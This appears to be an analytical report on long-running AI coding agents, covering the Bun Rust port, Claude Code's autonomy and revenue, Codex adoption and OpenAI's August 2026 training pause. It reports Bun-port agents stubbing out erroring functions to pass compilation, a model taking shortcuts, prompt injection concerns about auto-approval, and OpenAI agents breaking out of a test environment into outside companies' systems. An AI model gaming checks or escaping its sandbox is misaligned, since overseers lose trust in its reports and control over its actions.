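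A hierarchy of agents worked at Cursor. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh so that agents don't drift from the goal. The team also tried an agent that combined the workers' changes and checked their quality, but it slowed the work down, and the workers could resolve conflicts without it. GPT-5.2 stayed on task longer than Claude Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Lin thinks the wording of the prompts mattered more than the model or the harness.

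There is much less evidence about how good the browser is. Lin says that the agents built it from scratch, but he gives no test results and doesn't say which existing libraries it uses. Willison (2026), who interviewed Lin about the browser, FastRender, puts the number of agents in the thousands. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Conffab, 2026) reposts a note in which Willison describes how FastRender displayed Google's homepage, which is very simple. The page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus icon floated near one of them.

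Shortly before this, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He expected conformance suites, which are public tests of whether a browser follows web standards, to make the job much easier. After seeing FastRender, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. This evidence doesn't support that concession, because he had predicted a full browser and Lin reports no score on any of those suites.

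Two smaller experiments in Lin's post are closer to what software companies do every day. In one, agents moved Cursor's own code from the interface library Solid to another, React. This took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automated checks, but Lin says it still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster, and the team merged the code. In February 2026 Cursor offered a preview of its long-running agents to customers on several paid plans (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026).

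### The port of Bun

Bun was already in use when the agents started porting it, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to free memory that a program no longer needs, while JavaScript does this automatically. Bun has to combine the two, and its developers kept finding memory leaks and crashes. Rust frees most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, during which they could have done nothing else for its users, so the port would never have happened.

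Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the structure of the old code and left tidying for later. This gave the agents an original to compare with for each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files. Before they wrote any code, he spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, which produced a guide of about 600 lines, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Other agents read the code and proposed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner then tested the process on three files.

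The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the code, and some ran git commands that hid or erased the others' unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. The agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest, but none of that code worked yet.

Once all the files existed, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A workflow sorted the errors by file and divided them among the agents. The agents were asked to make everything compile, and some replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says both habits stopped within a few hours.

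Every agent that wrote code had at least two other Claude agents as reviewers. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled without errors but freed a block of memory while another library was still using it.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which was in TypeScript and so could test the Rust version without changes. On Linux it had about 60,000 tests with 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May 2026 the suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted, and Sumner merged the port. He had read a lot of the code alongside the Zig original, but he could not have read all million lines in 11 days.

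### From merge to stable release

The stable release came 98 days after the merge. In the meantime, early users and Anthropic ran the new version. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to it on 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code a month later and found that it contained the version number of the unreleased Bun. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but that hardly anyone noticed the switch otherwise.

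By 8 July he had counted 19 regressions (things that worked before the port broke them), and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that Bun's development server needed, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in the version that users received. In another case, a placeholder value that an agent had left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit that limit.

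Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun team, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be trusted to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. The 19 regressions show that he has a point. But many of the old bugs were memory errors in rare situations. Tests of ordinary behaviour easily miss those, while Rust's compiler rejects many of them. About 4% of the new code is marked "unsafe", which means the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks, so the protection is weaker there.

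Kelley also disputes how much of the improvement came from Rust. He says that Zig had always supported the form of optimisation that Sumner credits with a speed gain of 2% to 5%, and that part of the reduction in file size came from separate engineering work. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (2026) by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, partly support him, attributing much of the drop in memory and processor use to changes in how Bun allocates memory and schedules its clean-up. Even so, Kelley admits that he hadn't thought the technology was ready for a port like this.

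The clearest outside test comes from Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun. Its engineers had found that the old version leaked memory when a program read the same stored file repeatedly. In their test, the old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads, while the new one peaked at 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads. Database connections that used to hang after a pause also recovered. The port thus ran better than the original under one company's real workload, but the results don't isolate the effect of the language, since the new version may have included other fixes.

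Sumner had announced the stable release for 7 July but missed that date and several later ones. Just before the release, Piirainen, a Bun user, wrote in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. In one month a bot had made 15,800 commits and Sumner 790. Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August. It contained many new features and fixes besides the port, so the port can't account for the whole delay.

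Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September and fixed 202 issues, according to Jarred Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026). Version 1.4.3 fixed another 166 on 10 October. The counts mix old bugs with new ones, so they don't show how many bugs the port caused. The October release also added a type checker, which finds certain errors in TypeScript code before it runs. It is a port of Microsoft's checker, and the team again compared the copy with the original. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reports that the new checker passes all 51,210 of the original's conformance tests. The team also deliberately misconfigured 72 projects to see whether the two checkers would report the same errors.

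### Why these tasks suited agents

Carlini and Sumner could both check automatically whether a change had made the program better or worse. Carlini had compiler test suites and GCC, and Sumner had Bun's tests and the old code. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Gergely quotes, thinks Fable is best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". That fits the models' training with verifiable rewards.

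The tests also made the work easy to divide. Many agents can work through a list of a thousand failing tests or 16,000 compiler errors at the same time. When Carlini's agents reached the kernel and had only one large test left, 15 of the 16 agents were effectively wasted until he used GCC to split the test up.

The agents relied on existing reference programs, which limits how far these results extend. They didn't have to work out what a C compiler should do or what Bun's users wanted. Much ordinary software work consists of settling such questions, which no test suite can answer in advance. The results apply better to code migrations, which companies often put off for years because of the cost. Gergely thinks others can repeat Sumner's approach if they have a very thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code well and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Sumner created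 Bun, so few teams will have an engineer who knows their code as well as he knew his.

The savings are also uncertain. The $165,000 covers the tokens used before the merge, at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. It leaves out Sumner's time and the team's work over the next three months. The comparison with three engineers working for a year is Sumner's own estimate. A commenter in a forum thread on *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced idiomatic Rust, and that Bun will have to pay more to make its code idiomatic. Carlini's $20,000 likewise paid for a compiler that can't yet replace GCC.

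### Why line counts mislead

Line counts, which headlines about these projects tend to give, are a poor guide to what the agents achieved. FastRender has about ten times as many lines as the C compiler, but there is far less evidence that it works. Carlini noticed that agents often reimplemented functions the project already had, so he gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates, which improved the program while reducing its line count.

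Even for a single program, the line count depends on the method. Bun was meant to do the same things throughout the port. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The port added 1,009,272 lines, and by July Sumner put the Rust code at about 780,000.

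## Claude Code: from research preview to billions in revenue

Carlini's agents wrote the C compiler in Claude Code, which Anthropic had released as a research preview in February 2025 and opened to all customers that May. In July, Anthropic said Claude Code's revenue was more than $200 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). Weekly downloads had risen sixfold since June, to three million, though these included updates and automatic installations as well as downloads by new users. A year later, outside estimates of Claude Code's revenue were above $14 billion a year.

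### What users could newly delegate

At first, a programmer typically gave Claude Code one job at a time and, by default, had to stay nearby to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 still worked in a single conversation. A long job could therefore fill the context window.

Several features loosened these limits. The main agent can give part of a job to subagents, each with its own context window. If a change requires searching a large project, a subagent can do the search and return only the results. Parallel sessions let one person run several jobs at once, on their own machine or in the cloud. An expert can run dozens of agents at once. Sumner's port of Bun used about 64 at its peak. Routines start a saved task on a schedule, so recurring work, such as a nightly check for outdated libraries,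 can run without the user present.

Automatic approval probably did the most to lengthen unattended work, because an agent that needs frequent approval can't continue while its user is away. Willison thinks Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, since they soon tire of checking. But auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

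New models also let users delegate more. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini's compiler gives a rough idea of the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, since Opus 4.5 had not managed to build one that could handle large real programs. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market research firm Sacra, the range by late 2026 included Opus 5.5 for complex coding and Fable 5.1 for demanding, long-running projects.

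### The claim about November 2025

Many developers say coding agents became good enough for daily work in November 2025. In a May 2026 talk, Willison said that agents went from "often-work to mostly-work", meaning that a developer could now get real work done without spending most of the time fixing the agent's mistakes. He also said that this took a while to become clear.

Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, made a similar claim in *November Inflection* (2026). He singled out Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code, and quoted Adam Tornhill, who had written code for almost four decades. Tornhill wrote his last lines by hand in late 2025, without realising they would be his last, and has since directed agents that write the code. Fowler thinks the Christmas break reinforced the change, because people who had been too busy to experiment had two weeks to try the new models.

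Some of these accounts misdate GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) named "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" as the inflection point, and Fowler repeated this in May. In a later talk, Willison listed the models that successively took the lead in November as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Opus 4.5. The mistake matters a little because much of the enthusiasm dates from the holidays, when developers could use both the November models and GPT-5.2, so their impressions can't show which release made the difference.

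Benchmark scores rose steadily during this period, without a sudden jump. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose only slightly, but it was already near the benchmark's ceiling. METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4.5 was about 1.5 times GPT-5's from three months earlier, but its margin of error includes GPT-5's value.

Anthropic's records of its own staff are better evidence on reliability. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Both changes fit what Willison and Tornhill describe. But comparing August with December can't show that the change happened in November, and the people who build Claude Code's models are not typical users.

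Steady improvement in an agent's reliability can feel sudden. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes about 36% of such jobs. At 99% per step, it completes about 61%. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so this exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a small gain in reliability could let an agent finish most jobs without help, when before it needed help with most of them.

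The revenue figures suggest that users responded after a delay. Claude Code's run rate was over $1 billion in early December. In mid-February, Anthropic put it at over $2.5 billion, more than double its level on 1 January. The run rate on 1 January was therefore probably no more than about $1.25 billion, so it grew by roughly a quarter at most in December and then doubled in about six weeks. Weekly active users also doubled after 1 January, though Anthropic didn't say how many there were. This fits Fowler's point about the holidays. The claim about November is reasonable if it describes when the necessary models arrived, but most people changed their habits in the new year.

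### How long Claude Code works on its own

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, measured how much independence users gave their agents. For Claude Code, it recorded the length of each turn, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable.

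The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline came from newcomers, who changed the mix of sessions as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and from people returning from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks.

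The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation and that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool with bigger jobs. It describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it compares Claude Code's longest turns, which lasted 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable.

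The comparison only weakly supports an overhang. METR's five hours is the time the tasks would take a person, and an agent could do hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. The five-hour estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most paid work, and METR's first estimate at 80% was only 27 minutes. So the most ambitious users may already have been close to what the model could do reliably. Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more persuasive, because interventions fell while success rose. The Decoder points out that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft also argue that models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies have an interest in customers delegating more.

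Users gave Claude Code more autonomy as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

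That explanation is plausible, but some of the difference may come from the kind of people who become experienced users. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Claude Code also requires manual approval by default, and some users may have taken a while to change the setting.

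In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so interruptions often had little to do with danger. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This doesn't show that it asked at the right moments. Claude itself classified the reasons for stops and interruptions, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

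The turn lengths cover only interactive sessions. They probably exclude an agent that a script restarts around the clock, as in Carlini's experiment, and might also exclude the work that routines do overnight. The study is therefore better evidence of how people work alongside Claude Code than of the longest runs anyone has attempted.

### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions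 on average.

Over the period, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and these estimates rose by 27% on average. Anthropic considers them too coarse to take literally, but they suggest that users were handing over somewhat bigger jobs.

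Knowledge of the task seemed to matter more than a background in programming. People in software occupations achieved verified success in 34% of the sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Success counted as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. Users who appeared to be novices at the task achieved verified success in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher.

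Anthropic compared similar tasks from the same month to check that experts weren't just choosing easier ones. But models rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, which is harder to correct for. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went well could make its user look more expert, which would inflate the link between expertise and success. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether anyone kept the code after the session ended.

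### The quality faults of March and April 2026

In March 2026 users began complaining that Claude Code had become worse. By mid-April *Fortune* was covering them in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three separate changes.

The earliest change was a deliberate trade-off. Opus 4.6 sometimes spent so long reasoning that the program appeared to have frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. This shortened the waits and helped customers stay within their usage limits, and in Anthropic's tests the results were only slightly worse on most tasks. But users noticed the drop in quality, and most never changed the setting back, even after Anthropic made it more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April and said the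 change had been the wrong trade-off.

Meanwhile, on 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing earlier computation, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

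On 16 April, alongside Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to limit most text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April and reset all subscribers' usage limits three days later.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that each change affected different customers at different times, which made the complaints hard to tell apart from normal grumbling. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments hid it from Anthropic's own staff. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given access to the related projects, but Opus 4.6 did not.

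Willison (2026) stresses in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the faults were in the harness, not the models. People who used the same models through Anthropic's API, without Claude Code, were unaffected. Benchmarks run that way would have shown normal scores throughout, even though paying customers had a worse agent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar earlier case, in which infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

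### Models with restricted access

In April 2026, Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it broadly, so most Claude Code users could not use it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic said its researchers had used the model to find serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. An agent that can find such flaws can help defenders fix them or attackers exploit them. On 1 June, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic planned to release models of this class within weeks.

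METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview described a model that ordinary customers couldn't use at the time. Sacra reports that Anthropic has since offered the same underlying model with different safeguards as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and that Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Most customers therefore get much of the model's capability, with more restrictions on its use.

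The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Anthropic disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, published in October 2026.

### Revenue: company figures and outside estimates

Anthropic's public figures for Claude Code's revenue are run rates. In December 2025, the company named Netflix, Spotify and KPMG among the customers behind the first $1 billion in annual run rate, according to *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* on the Russian news site vc.ru. By February 2026, companies accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue, and business subscriptions had quadrupled since the start of the year.

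The figures for spring and summer come from outside Anthropic. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives figures for March to June without naming a source. For July and August it cites TickerTrends, a data platform that extrapolates from Anthropic's February figure using its own data.

| Date | Claude Code run rate | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
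| July 2025 | Over $200 million | Company figure |
| December 2025 | Over $1 billion | Company figure |
| February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Company figure |
| End of March 2026 | Over $6 billion | Press figure, no source named |
| End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion | Press figure, no source named |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion | Press figure, no source named |
| 6 July 2026 | $14.26 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
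| 3 August 2026 | $14.50 billion | TickerTrends estimate |
| 10 August 2026 | $15.12 billion | TickerTrends estimate |

If the spring figures are roughly right, revenue rose by about two thirds in April, so the quality faults did little to slow sales. Data from Weave, which tracks more than 200 companies, gives some independent support for very fast growth. Huxiu cites it as showing that the number of active Claude Code users tripled in the first half of 2026 and the cost per user more than doubled, which implies that spending rose at least sixfold. The estimates in the table imply roughly an elevenfold rise since 1 January, but they include customers who started during the year.

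TickerTrends estimates growth of 5.2% over the four weeks to 10 August. Nearly all of it came in the last week, and the estimate rose by less than 2% between 6 July and 3 August. No one has checked the model against company data since February, so small weekly movements may be noise. The broader slowdown since spring is large enough to be more credible.

A flat July is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's total revenue, however. The company's run rate rose by more than $18 billion between the end of May and the end of July, to about $65 billion. If Claude Code added almost nothing in July, other sales must have supplied nearly all of that month's growth. They may have, because Anthropic earns most of its money by selling access to its models, including to competing coding tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot. TickerTrends may also have missed some of Claude Code's growth.

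The company-wide run rates have held up better. According to a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic calculates them by adding 13 times the last 28 days of pay-as-you-go sales to 12 times monthly subscription income. When the company announced a run rate of $47 billion in late May, Willison (2026) disagreed with people who dismissed such numbers because they came from Anthropic. He argued that lying to investors would be securities fraud and that the prospectus would soon reveal the real revenue. The prospectus supports him, showing that Anthropic booked $11.6 billion in the second quarter, equivalent to $46 billion a year.

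Anthropic ended 2025 with an annual revenue run rate of about $9 billion, but Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that its revenue for the year was $4.59 billion. Sacra puts revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion, so quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These figures cover the whole company, but Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* calls Claude Code a key driver of its growth.

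### Why growth slowed

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Huxiu makes the same case in more detail, arguing that programmers were the easiest customers to win because tests could show them whether an agent had succeeded, and that most of the most eager had joined by July. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That leaves them less room to add hours, though they can still run more agents at once.

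Anthropic earns much less per person from uses other than programming. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), people who use its Enterprise plan for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month on average. If the market among programmers is close to saturated, Anthropic would need a great many of these users, or much heavier use by each, to keep up its earlier growth.

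In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi gives more weight to the models as a cause of the slowdown. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra can't explain a slowdown in July, because OpenAI still hadn't released it in late August. He also mentions claims that use falls in the summer.

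Price cuts explain only a small part of the slower growth. Anthropic estimates that they reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%. A limited supply of computing power also constrained growth. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, which lowered its profit margin and suggests that it hadn't secured enough in advance.

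It is unclear from the latest figures whether Claude Code is close to its limit. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's total run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, up 23% in three months, and thezvi expects Opus 5.5 to speed up growth in the fourth quarter. Investors evidently did not expect demand to stall. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and that the shares closed 17% higher on 19 November, their first day of trading.

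## Codex: 20 million weekly users and the models OpenAI held back

Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) puts OpenAI's Codex at about 600,000 weekly users early in 2026, less than a quarter of Claude Code's number. By late August OpenAI counted 20 million, though by then the count included a second product. That summer OpenAI also paused part of its training and delayed its most capable model, and in September it shelved the next model.

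### A slow start and a fast spring

OpenAI released Codex as a command-line tool in April 2025 and added the cloud agent later that spring. Huxiu blames Codex's slow start partly on timing, since Claude Code had already set the standard for such tools. OpenAI also treated Codex as a research project and gave it far fewer resources than ChatGPT, and Codex worked poorly on Windows.

OpenAI trained some models for Codex, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. On 2 February it released a Mac app that let one person supervise several agents. People downloaded the app more than a million times in its first week, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Codex users more than tripled since beginning of 2026*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that weekly users had more than tripled since the start of the year. Fortune (2026) reported in March that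 the number of weekly users had more than tripled with the new model. Because the app and the model came out within days of each other, we can't tell from these totals which attracted more people.

In April OpenAI added computer use to Codex, a feature it had first sold in Operator, and in June it added plug-ins for specific office jobs. The table gives the main user counts for 2026.

| Date | Weekly users | Products counted |
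| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the year | About 600,000 | Codex |
| 4 March | Over 1.6 million | Codex |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex |
| Two weeks later | 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | About 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The early figures are slightly inconsistent. Three times 600,000 is 1.8 million, but in March, after Altman's announcement, OpenAI claimed only "more than 1.6 million". The figure for the start of the year may therefore have been closer to 500,000.

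From 4 March to 2 June, the number of Codex users roughly tripled, doubling every 55 days on average. Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reports that Codex went from 3 million to 4 million users in two weeks in April. OpenAI announced 5 million about six weeks later, in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Companies choose when to announce round numbers, so the dates are imprecise, but growth had probably slowed by early summer. By then, about 20% of users were analysts, marketers and other knowledge workers, a group that was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

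### A second product in the count

On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6, moved the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop program and launched ChatGPT Work, as 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. ChatGPT Work uses Codex's technology for research, documents and other office tasks. Three days later OpenAI announced 6 million users, and from then on its totals combined Codex and ChatGPT Work. The last count for Codex alone was 5 million, in early June.

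Under the combined definition, the total rose from 6 million to 10 million in nine days, then doubled to 20 million in a month. Calculating a growth rate from June's 5 million to August's 20 million would be a mistake, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the additional 15 million people used Codex, or how many Codex users switched to Work for the same tasks.

iFeng's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't explain in July what made a user "active". Some of the new users may have been ChatGPT customers who had tried an agent once. OpenAI also encouraged people to try the agents by resetting everyone's usage limits at each milestone and temporarily removing a five-hour limit for several paid plans.

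Still, traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours of the launch, and OpenAI had trouble keeping up with demand. When OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic responded within hours by extending a discount on Claude Fable 5 and raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%.

The August figure appears to be the latest. At a press briefing on 2 December, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and more than 100 million paying ones. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives no newer count for Codex or Work from that briefing.

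The next count may not be comparable either. OpenAI plans to bring Work's features into ordinary chat and keep Codex separate, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. If OpenAI then counts everyone who asks ChatGPT to build a presentation as an agent user, the total could jump without much change in how people use ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT's existing users add

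Before using a new product, people normally have to hear about it, open an account, perhaps enter payment details, and install it. ChatGPT's users had already done most of this when OpenAI put Work and Codex beside the ordinary chat window. The number of agent users then depended mainly on how many people already used ChatGPT and what share of them tried the new features.

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in July, so the first 10 million agent users were about 1.1% of them. Anthropic had no comparable base. It disclosed about 40 million customers in total when it went public in November, so 20 million agent users would have been half of them.

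Adoption through an existing product is hard to forecast from a growth curve because it tends to jump when the company changes that product. In early June, a forecast for 21 August based on Codex's spring growth would have been about 14 million users, well below the 20 million that OpenAI reported for the two products. Extending the later rate, a doubling every 31 days, would have given about 200 million users by 2 December, which is hard to believe because it is twice the number of people who pay for ChatGPT.

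Access also doesn't guarantee use. In June, 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex, compared with 17% of its business subscribers and less than 1% of individual ones, according to an internal study described in Blasting News' *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's staff are unusual users, since many write software for a living and can ask the people who built Codex for help. But the gap is so wide that most subscribers evidently had little reason to use Codex or didn't know what to use it for.

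OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, about 81% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that OpenAI estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes, and about 26% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. These figures include requests that Codex failed to complete. Because a single long request is enough for a user to be counted, the shares also rise as people use Codex more often.

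Since August 2025 the number of non-developers using Codex had grown 137-fold among individual users and 12-fold within OpenAI. Multiples are large when the starting number is small, so these figures don't show that individual users were catching up with OpenAI's employees. Within OpenAI, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that employees generated with the company's AI tools each week, measured in tokens. The average employee's share was a little over 85%, so a minority of very heavy users pushed up the overall share.

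Weekly user counts also don't measure the change in how much each agent does. Codex's cloud version can now open an app in its own browser or desktop, reproduce a reported bug and check that the fix works. Punto Informatico's *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop* cites OpenAI figures showing that the average active cloud session now uses 3.7 times as many tokens a day as a session on a user's own machine, up from 0.8 times in the launch week in September.

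OpenAI has more users than Anthropic but less revenue. Mediasat puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion a quarter and Anthropic's latest quarter at $17 billion, though the two companies account for some sales differently. At Workato, a software company, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding tool use in July and Codex for 20%, according to Huxiu. This is only one company at one point in time, but it shows that a product with a huge number of users can still be the second choice of professional programmers.

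TickerTrends put Codex's revenue run rate at $8.83 billion in August by estimating OpenAI's revenue from businesses and assuming that 45% of it came from Codex. Because that share is fixed, the estimate rises whenever business revenue does, even if customers are spending the extra money on other OpenAI products.

### The August pause and the staged release of GPT-6 Astra

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not say when the pause began or ended. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. Separately, OpenAI had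 early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules.

Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so it was narrower than some headlines suggested. The number of agent users doubled between 21 July and 21 August, so any effect on adoption was too small to notice. People were using models that OpenAI had already finished, and a pause in training mainly affects later models.

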